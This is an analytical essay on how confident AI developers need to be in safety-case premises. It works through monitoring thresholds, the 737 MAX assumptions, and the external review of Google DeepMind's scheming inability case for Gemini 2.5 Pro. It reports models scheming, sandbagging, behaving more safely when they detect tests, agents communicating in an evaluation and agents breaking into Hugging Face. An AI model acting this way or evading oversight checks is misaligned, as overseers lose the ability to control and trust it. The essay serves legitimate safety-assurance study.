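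The cautious rule takes account of evidence and is harder to manipulate by choosing weights, but it can be expensive. Limiting the agent to internal tools gives up £3.61 million of expected value if the right credence is 0.99, while using it for all software gives up only £1.85 million if the right credence is 0.85. The company might reasonably risk giving up the £1.85 million if all the losses were its own. The cautious rule is easier to justify if customers would bear most of the losses without having agreed to the risk.

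It also gives one very pessimistic expert a lot of influence. At a credence of 0.4, even using the agent for internal tools has an expected loss of £0.6 million. The experts should therefore have to explain the ends of the range, which may lead them back to a specific objection. Perhaps the expert at 0.85 thinks reviewers would miss a flaw spread across several small changes. The company could test this by hiding such flaws in code and asking the reviewers to find them. If the reviewers found enough of them to narrow the experts' range to 0.95–0.99, the company would use the agent for all software under both the cautious rule and the expected-value rule.

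## How monitoring and fallback plans change the confidence needed

A developer with too little confidence in a premise can look for better evidence or cancel the release. It can also lower the confidence it needs by reducing the damage a mistake would do. One way is to accept the premise provisionally, which means acting on it while watching for signs that it is false and keeping a plan ready in case they appear. For example, a hiker might set out under a clear sky but carry a raincoat and turn back if she hears thunder.

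### How early detection lowers the threshold

Suppose a developer wants to offer the public a model that runs on the developer's own computers, and the premise is that the model can't help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. If the premise is true, releasing the model gains 10 units compared with holding it back. If it is false, attackers will do 20 units of damage a day until the developer switches the model off. Without monitoring, the developer would take 50 days to do this and the loss would be 1,000 units, so the confidence threshold is 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990. If monitoring lets the developer switch the model off after five days, the loss is 100 units and the threshold falls to 100/110, or about 0.909.

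If monitoring works only nine times in ten, the expected loss is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 190, and the threshold is 0.95.

| Chance that monitoring works | Expected loss if the premise is false | Confidence threshold | Largest tolerable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 550 | 0.982 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 190 | 0.950 | 5.0% |
| 99% | 109 | 0.916 | 8.4% |
| 100% | 100 | 0.909 | 9.1% |

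Mediocre monitoring therefore helps very little. A system that misses half of all failures raises the tolerable doubt by less than one percentage point.

The developer also has to decide how much to spend on monitoring. With a credence of 0.98, the release has an expected value of −10.2 without monitoring and 6.0 with monitoring that works nine times in ten. Monitoring adds 16.2, but the developer should pay at most 6.0 for it, because holding the model back has an expected value of zero. If false alarms interrupted the service often enough to remove a fifth of the benefit, the gain would fall from 10 to 8 and the credence needed for release would rise from 0.95 to about 0.96.

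### When watching is not enough

Early detection helps only if the damage builds up slowly enough for someone to interrupt it. If half of the 1,000 units of damage happened at once and the rest spread evenly over the 50 days, stopping after five days would still leave a loss of 550 and a threshold of 0.982. If all the damage happened at once, monitoring wouldn't lower the threshold at all. Monitoring also wouldn't help much if the developer had published the model for anyone to copy, because the developer could detect misuse but not stop it. In the last two cases, the developer needs the full 0.990 before it acts.

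The claim that monitoring works is also a premise. Its value as a backup depends on how often it works when the premise it backs up is false, which may be less often than usual. For example, a developer might know that its monitoring catches 90% of ordinary misuse. But a model that can invent new kinds of attack might also help attackers hide them, so the monitoring could catch a smaller share of those attacks.

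Barrett and colleagues point out that developers can't be confident of detecting attacks they can't specify in advance. In that case, nobody can say whether the 90% or the 50% row of the table applies.

The resilience that Barrett and colleagues recommend would make this uncertainty matter less. Suppose good backups at the companies most exposed to attack limited the total damage to 300, even if nobody detected the attack early. The threshold would then be between 0.909 and 0.968, however well the monitoring worked. Without the backups, it could be as high as 0.990.

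### Assumption-based planning

Military planners had to deal with unforeseen change when the Cold War ended. They had usually planned for one most likely future based on current trends, which works badly when no single future is likely. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

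1. Find the important assumptions, whose failure would require significant changes to the plan.
2. Find which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the period of the plan.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually aim to keep an assumption true.
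5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with someone who plans to drive an unreliable car to a dinner date. Having the car repaired is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour beforehand if their car would be available to borrow is a hedging action. In terms of the confidence threshold, shaping raises the credence in a premise, while hedging lowers the loss if the premise is false.

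The 1993 report also describes how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell planned a gas platform that would cost billions of dollars. The case for building it depended on gas prices staying high. Shell's planners realised that prices could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European countries stopped limiting its share of their gas market to 35%. They worked out who might lead Soviet reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for signs of change. Meanwhile, Shell worked to reduce the cost of the platform and avoided paying high prices for oil fields. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

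This is one success, and Shell might have done well anyway. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that following a single plan over time can't show whether the method works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. The method helps planners find the assumptions that need a confidence threshold, but it doesn't specify how confident planners must be before they rely on them.

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and difficult to fake. A lack of reported cyberattacks fails this test because attackers may be hiding. Staged attacks are better because the developer knows when each one began and can measure how long the monitoring took to detect it.

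To decide whether an action can wait for a warning, Dewar and colleagues first ask whether the warning will come early enough for the action to take effect. If not, they ask whether the action would still be quick enough after the assumption has failed. If the answer to both questions is no, planners should consider acting now. Suppose a hospital needs two weeks to switch from an AI system to another method of diagnosis, but a failure without warning would harm patients within three days. The hospital should have the other method ready before it starts using the system.

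### Expiry dates and triggers

Dewar and colleagues set a time limit before looking for vulnerable assumptions, because almost any assumption could become false given enough time. A safety case can similarly give a premise an expiry date. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.98 in a premise today and thinks it has a 1% chance each month of becoming false. Without new evidence, the credence falls to about 0.951 after three months and 0.941 after four. If the threshold is 0.95, the developer should renew the evidence within three months or stop relying on the premise.

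An expiry date covers changes that nobody noticed, but a safety case can also name triggers, which are noticeable events that reopen a premise immediately. Besides new threats and more capable models, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists model updates and changes in where the system is used. It also recommends collecting reports of near misses and strange behaviour. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which is about automated vehicles, adds new laws, standards and best practices, although it treats evidence from the road as the main reason to revise an argument.

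Premises about how a test is set up may need triggers too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated during an OpenAI evaluation.

A trigger is useful only if someone is watching for it and knows what to do next. A developer could record this beside each premise, as in these invented entries:

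| Premise | Trigger | Expiry | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects novel attacks within one day | A staged or real attack goes unnoticed for longer | 3 months | Restrict the model to vetted customers |
| Staff can take the model offline within one day | A shutdown drill takes longer | 6 months | Let the data centre's operator cut off access |
| Nobody outside the company has a copy of the model | Someone downloads the model's files without permission | 1 month | None, because the company can't recall a copy |

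The empty fallback in the last row warns a reviewer that this premise needs much more confidence at the start.

In 2015, Ewen Denney and colleagues introduced the dynamic safety case, which engineers keep updating with data from operation. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), links between the argument and its supporting material help engineers detect when the system's operation violates an assumption they made during design. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors typically report whether a system has violated a constraint, but not how much confidence engineers should still have in the safety claim. Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that researchers still needed to work out when and how developers of the most advanced AI models should update their safety cases after release.

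### Updating confidence during operation

A developer can treat a period without alarms as evidence for a premise, and this evidence is stronger if a false premise would probably have caused an alarm by then. Suppose the developer starts with a credence of 0.95 in the premise, and the monitoring gives no false alarms. If a false premise had a 90% chance of setting off an alarm during that period, silence raises the credence to about 0.995, which might justify a wider release. If the chance was only 10%, the credence rises to only about 0.955.

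Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a more cautious method. They attach "safety performance indicators" to claims in a safety case. Each indicator compares a measurement with a limit, and crossing the limit counts as evidence against the claim. As in Herd and colleagues' earlier work, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

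One test of the method used software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, the software had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (about 95.7%). During simulated driving, a monitor examined ten video frames at a time and counted a violation for each frame in which the software missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Eight frames without a violation and two with one would give a belief of 0.67 that the software was staying within the limit, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

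The method then updates the claim about the software in two steps. First, it adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty. Second, it moves some belief directly to disbelief, and more of it when there are more violations. The second step matters because a long record can hide a recent failure. Simply adding the ten frames to the 2,440 earlier observations would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.59%.

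Confidence rises slowly while nothing goes wrong and drops as soon as there is a failure. In one simulation, belief in the claim fell immediately when the software missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and then slowly recovered. A short drive at night produced too little evidence to remove much of the uncertainty.

The second step deliberately departs from the ordinary rules of probability, so the resulting belief isn't a credence, and a developer can't compare it with a threshold of 0.95. It is better to treat a sudden drop in that belief as a reason to investigate or restrict the system. Herd and Heinemann mention an alternative by Denney and Pai that updates ordinary probabilities, and think the two methods could work together.

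The simulation also made monitoring easier than it would be on a road, because the monitor had the position of every cone and could count the ones the software missed. A real car would need another way to detect missed cones, just as a developer needs some way to learn about attacks that its monitoring missed. Herd and Heinemann add that engineers would have to choose the limits carefully. Their method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although a car may pass the same badly placed cones for several seconds.

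One proposal is to gradually increase the uncertainty about a claim when no fresh evidence arrives, which would prevent an old test from supporting the claim indefinitely.

### The pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same model crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. In both accidents, a false sensor reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

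Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. It classed this hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to respond in time. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which the US National Transportation Safety Board published in September 2019, lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
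- This would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the force they needed to hold the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing based these assumptions on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and used them for all its models. In one guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce the force on the controls. Boeing also tested pilots' responses to the failure in a simulator, but reproduced only the movement of the tail. In the accidents, the faulty reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The simulator tests couldn't show whether pilots would identify the right problem among these alarms.

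The safety assessment relied on the pilots for both monitoring and fallback, but the fault that activated MCAS also made their job harder. Suppose pilots respond too late to 1 in 1,000 faults when only the tail moves, but to 1 in 5 when several alarms also go off. An assessment using the first figure would underestimate the chance of a late response by a factor of 200.

Boeing and the FAA had several reasons to reopen the assumptions before the second crash. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study warned that the methods for checking how people would respond to failures needed improvement. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX says that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed a response in about four seconds, according to CBS News. Six internal reports mentioned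 the slow response, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines.

One slow response in 20 tests doesn't prove that most pilots would be slow, but there would be only a 2% chance of seeing one if just 1 pilot in 1,000 took that long. This was enough to justify more tests, given how many people a late response could kill.

In March 2016, Boeing decided to change how MCAS worked at low speeds. It was right to reassess the hazard, and after pilots did so in a simulator, it kept the classification as "major". But the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests never examined the combined effect of the alarms, so repeating the same kind of test couldn't reveal that effect.

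The next warning came in service, when a different crew flying the Lion Air plane had the same fault. They corrected several movements of the tail before the captain switched off the motor that drove it. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed safely, but they had not responded as Boeing assumed. They reported some of the cockpit alerts to an engineer, and the plane crashed on its next flight.

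Nine days after that crash, the FAA told airlines to add details about the fault to the emergency procedure, including an instruction to leave the motor off. The procedure still depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding correctly. In February 2019, a senior FAA official described the crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and blamed the pilots' performance, according to the House Transportation Committee. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor, but the tail was already pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

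The NTSB, which based its findings on preliminary accident reports, recommended that Boeing consider how every alarm a fault could trigger would affect the pilots' response and, where needed, change the design, procedures or training to limit the harm if pilots did not respond as assumed. It wanted the FAA to require the same of other manufacturers, because the guidance Boeing had followed let them make similar assumptions about their own aircraft.

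## The premises of Google DeepMind's scheming case, and their outside review

Boeing relied on pilots to catch a software failure in time. Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend, relies on a similar premise about the people who supervise an AI. The case, published in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann, Wang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not good enough at scheming to cause severe harm.

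### The argument and what it takes as given

Phuong and colleagues do not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro shares its developer's aims. They make an inability argument, which is meant to hold even if it doesn't:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

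Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is easier to support because the model need only lack one of the two abilities. If a developer is 90% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the awareness, and these are independent, the developer should be 98% confident that it lacks at least one. But if the developer is only 70% confident in the first premise, it can't be more than 70% confident that both premises are true, however many tests the model fails.

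Phuong and colleagues support the first premise mainly by comparing AI agents with employees. Oversight has usually stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so they infer that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled people to succeed. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* separated the comparison's premises and examined the support for each.

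| Premise | Support in the case | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | A short paragraph, labelled as threat modelling and examples | An intuitive analogy, with no case studies or data |
| AI agents will receive at least as much oversight as employees | The comparison itself | Doubtful, because developers save money by supervising less |
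| AIs resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight | The comparison itself | Doubtful, because AIs work faster and produce more for people to check |
| Severe harm needs at least basic situational awareness | Two works cited as expert consensus | Awareness matters, but neither work shows that this is the minimum |

One of the two works cited for the last premise also describes ways an AI could go wrong without any situational awareness. For example, a person might give the AI information or access that it would otherwise need situational awareness to obtain.

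Phuong and colleagues raised several of these doubts themselves, including the speed of AI agents and the incentive to supervise them less, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate the risk from each doubt or explain why it was acceptable, so a reader can't tell whether they assessed the doubts or only listed them.

### What the tests showed about a 2025 model

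The evidence for the second premise comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an example of each. In the stealth test, the model does customer support work that it could finish faster by breaking rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. In the awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write, and it has to notice the limit to complete a longer task.

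Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the ability levels at which the company would consider extra safeguards against misalignment.

The eleven awareness tests provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would, because nine of them check whether the model realises that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. If a model with basic awareness would fail any one test half the time, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of failing nine independent tests, but a 1 in 2 chance of failing all nine if they always gave the same result. A model with basic awareness might also fail because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly.

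The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth. Another depended heavily on planning, and one measured persuasion more than stealth. On two of the five, the comparison with people counted against the claim. Few people had taken the tests, and Phuong and colleagues warned readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt". They also called their pass marks "somewhat arbitrary".

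Both sets of tests have two further problems. Phuong and colleagues took no measures to rule out deliberate underperformance by the model. They also tested the model largely on its own, whereas a company would normally add tools, memory and instructions. The reviewers drew up a plan of a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work, and the tests covered only one of these, the language model.

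Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They gave these judgements in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that relies mainly on answering objections. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. They then divided up checking the logic, weighing the evidence, mapping routes to harm and building arguments against the case. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the natural tendency of people who write a safety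 case to look for support for it.

Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company and had to reconstruct information it might already have had. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or published it only as research. They judged it as support for a release, which is a demanding standard for a research paper. They praised it for setting out its structure and some of its weaknesses more clearly than most published justifications for releasing an AI model.

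One of the reviewers' main objections was that Phuong and colleagues never defined "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as those serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and had left society to decide the exact boundary. The reviewers replied that a developer must still say how much harm its case covers. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

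The outside reviewers found no assessment of criticality in Google DeepMind's scheming case. Criticality depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it. The reviewers' own assessment suggested it was high, because the harm would be severe by definition, the model might have access to widely used products, and scheming is difficult to control because it is covert.

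The case also did not give a numerical level of confidence in its main claim. Its summary describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, while its diagram states that the model "could not" cause severe harm. The reviewers did not calculate a figure either, because they thought it would mean little while serious objections remained unresolved.

The reviewers describe METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the closest comparable work, and say they had less contact with Google DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's summer 2025 models, and in March 2026 it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot report concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was "very low" but not completely negligible, a rating that a board can't compare with a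 risk limit. METR agreed about the level of risk but questioned parts of the argument and evidence.

### Whether the counterexamples refute the premise

The reviewers looked for cases of people under ordinary oversight causing severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article they cite gives £2.3 billion as the upper limit. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million.

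Knight Capital's loss is less than half the amount the reviewers' definition of severe harm requires. CrowdStrike's is large enough if the estimate is roughly right. The premise that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm" allows no exceptions, so this one example is enough to refute it as worded.

But the argument is about a model that causes harm deliberately and in secret, whereas CrowdStrike's staff were trying to send out a working update. Their accident wouldn't refute a narrower premise, that people who intend severe harm can't cause it under ordinary oversight unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they are doing.

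The accident is still evidence against the narrower premise, because it shows that a very harmful change can pass a company's checks when nobody is hiding anything. How much it should lower confidence in the premise depends on what share of harmful changes such checks normally stop. Suppose they stop 999 in every 1,000. Then 100 independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once if nobody intervened after the failures. An AI that makes far more changes than any employee would have more chances to get a harmful one through, so a failure rate that is acceptable for employees might be too high for an AI.

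The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 on positions a trader had hidden. The case is closer to scheming than either software failure, since the trader deceived his employer. It refutes the literal premise too, but it fits the claim that someone who causes severe harm covertly needs stealth. It is hard to say whether the trader's stealth was "top human-level", because Phuong and colleagues did not define that term precisely.

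Google DeepMind could defend the case by adopting the narrower premise, but it would then have to narrow its conclusion too. The diagram claims that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", which covers mistakes as well as scheming. The reviewers understood the claim to be intentionally this broad, on the assumption that ordinary oversight would prevent both. The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to that assumption. A case limited to scheming would avoid this counterexample, but the company would need a separate argument about mistakes.

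### Google DeepMind's stated position

Google DeepMind used a narrower version in November 2025. It said it had argued that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm through the three threats it expected to be important: sabotage of code, research and people's decisions. It described research on this approach as early-stage and set no explicit criteria for how much risk was acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 had likewise described its misalignment levels as exploratory and illustrative.

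Google DeepMind had called the approach exploratory, but it still relied on the approach's central premise when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts concluded that this deception was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. This reasoning depends on the premise that severe harm requires those abilities.

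In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a level for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches it, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. The level requires only enough stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which seems less demanding than top human-level stealth. The company therefore depends less on the premise that ordinary oversight would stop anyone but an expert.

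The company still treats a related premise about less capable models as settled. It assumes that a model that reaches none of the framework's levels "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm, so it will consider that model's risk acceptable. This reasoning would not cover a route to harm that requires none of the listed abilities.

### Applying a threshold and a risk limit to the oversight premise

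Google DeepMind has not published the figures needed to test its oversight premise, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to change its live systems, with people approving each change. The company knows the agent cannot act as stealthily as the best humans. The premise is that the people approving its changes will therefore prevent severe harm.

The agent is worth £10 million a year, and a severe incident would cost £5 billion. The yearly chance of an incident is 1 in 100,000 if the premise is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. The 1 in 100 figure already allows for the possibility that the agent never tries to do harm. The company's credence in the premise is 0.95, and its risk limit is 1 in 10,000 per year.

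If the premise is true, the expected cost of an incident is £50,000, so the company gains £9.95 million by using the agent. If it is false, the expected cost is £50 million and the company loses £40 million. The company therefore breaks even at a credence of 40/49.95, or about 0.80. At a credence of 0.95, it can expect to gain about £7.5 million a year, but the chance of a severe incident is about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. To stay within the limit, the company needs a credence of about 0.991.

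| Change to the example | Credence needed for expected value | Credence needed for the risk limit | Verdict at a credence of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.991 | Worthwhile, but over the limit |
| No risk at all if the premise is true | 0.80 | 0.990 | Worthwhile, but over the limit |
| The agent is worth £60 million | Any | 0.991 | Worthwhile, but over the limit |
| An incident costs £50 billion | 0.981 | 0.991 | Not worthwhile, and over the limit |
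| The risk if the premise is false is 1 in 1,000 | Any | 0.909 | Acceptable on both tests |
| The risk limit is 1 in 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.901 | Acceptable on both tests |

The company could make the agent acceptable by reducing the harm that would follow if the premise were false, perhaps by letting the agent change only test systems. Better evidence could also help, since a credence of 0.995 would pass both tests in the original example. Finding more benefits wouldn't help, because the risk limit doesn't depend on them.

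The gaps the reviewers found correspond to inputs in this calculation. The definition of severe harm affects the estimate of how much harm an incident would do. The deployment description and criticality assessment affect the estimate of how likely an incident is if the premise is false. The criteria for acceptable risk set the limit on risk, and the confidence assessment gives the credence in the premise. Without these inputs, neither Google DeepMind nor an outsider can show that the premise is likely enough to be treated as settled.

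### How long the evidence lasts

Phuong and colleagues limited their case to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers thought this limit too informal because it was not tied to anything measurable. They recommended stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. A developer has particular reason to do this because it is working to improve some of the abilities that the case says are missing. Planning and awareness of the task's setting, for example, make an AI agent more useful to customers. Tests of stealth are also useful only for a limited time, since a sufficiently stealthy model could hide its ability from them.

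Later results on the same kinds of test were mixed. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only one of four stealth tests. Google DeepMind reported gains for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant levels. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release, notes that the company gave no details. Without them, outsiders can't check how close the model came.

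*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* examines the models' tendencies rather than their abilities. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor pushed them harder. Gemini 3 models showed noticeably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test, which usually made them behave more safely, so they might misbehave more often in real use.

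An inability argument is supposed to hold whatever a model tends to do, so these rates don't refute it. They matter if the argument's premises are false, because a model more inclined to misbehave is then more likely to cause harm. In the earlier example, they could raise the 1 in 100 chance of an incident when the oversight premise is false.

Stephen Barrett led both the external review and the August 2026 study of RobotCorp, the fictional robotics company. In the study, Barrett and colleagues argue that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems as AI improves. They cite the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

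### RobotCorp inherits the oversight premise

RobotCorp's coding agent is based on Gemini 2.5, so Barrett and colleagues first examined whether the company could reuse Google DeepMind's case as part of its own, as a carmaker might rely on a supplier's safety case for a component.

The case did not fit RobotCorp because Phuong and colleagues wrote it for use inside Google, under Google's oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not receive. The threshold for severe harm was also too high. RobotCorp considers any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million unacceptable, whereas the reviewers had taken severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion, so the case could hold even if an agent caused a $50 million loss.

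RobotCorp also inherited the premise that a company's oversight works as well against an AI as it does against employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew it because it contains no quantity, so no measurement could show whether it was true. They left it in the document, marked as withdrawn, so later readers could see what had changed.

They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks catch at least a stated proportion of harmful changes before the code enters its products. The claim specifies how capable the agent is and requires a false-alarm rate that the developers can tolerate. RobotCorp would test it by planting harmful changes and counting how many the checks catch. The test needs to be large, because checks that really caught 95% of harmful changes would still have about an 8% chance of catching all of 50 planted ones. That chance would fall below 5% with 59 planted changes, or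 with 299 if the checks really caught 99%.

The new claim relies on a set of checks and does not require people to be cleverer than the agent. Every change goes through these checks, which run where the agent can't alter them and use tools chosen to miss different faults. They examine the agent's changes both separately and together. Barrett and colleagues had collected ten objections to the old oversight argument. Four were to the assumption that a human reviewer can outdo the agent, and they no longer apply now that the assumption has been withdrawn.

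The replacement premise is testable, but nobody has tested it. RobotCorp is imaginary, and Barrett and colleagues did not set the proportion that the checks must catch and marked the evidence as still to be gathered. They also did not resolve the serious objection that several checks might fail for the same reason. The study shows how to make a vague premise measurable, but not that the new premise is more likely to be true.

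They also required the probability of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000, and divided that limit among three causes.

| Cause of harm | Share of the limit |
|---|---|
| People acting maliciously | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

They acknowledge that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 limit from anything. If RobotCorp renewed the case four times a year and only just met the limit each time, its yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,500.

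The share for scheming shows how much confidence the new oversight claim would need. Suppose that scheming could cause harm only if the claim were false, and that the chance of harm over the three months would then be 1 in 100. The acceptable chance that the claim is false would be 0.25%. If physical limits on the robots' movements prevented nine out of ten of those harms, it would rise to 2.5%. RobotCorp's case includes physical limits that the agent's code can't override, and these could make a larger difference than several more rounds of testing.

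Barrett and colleagues limited the claim to one version of the model, one set of supporting software and one set of permissions. After a change to any of them, the agent could suggest code but not add it to the product until the checks had passed new tests. This prevents anyone from applying the premise to a more capable model without re-examining it, which could happen if the claim were valid for a fixed three months.

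They kept Google DeepMind's inability argument in RobotCorp's case as extra support, but expected to remove it from a future version. Elsewhere in the study they had called the argument flawed, so relying on it made their case inconsistent.

They also changed the decision facing RobotCorp's head of product development from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying to develop the checks and collect evidence. A mistake about oversight would then waste money but would not put an untested agent's code into robots, so the decision needs much less confidence in the premise. Barrett and colleagues did not compare the cost of that work with the value of the agent, which RobotCorp would need to do before deciding.
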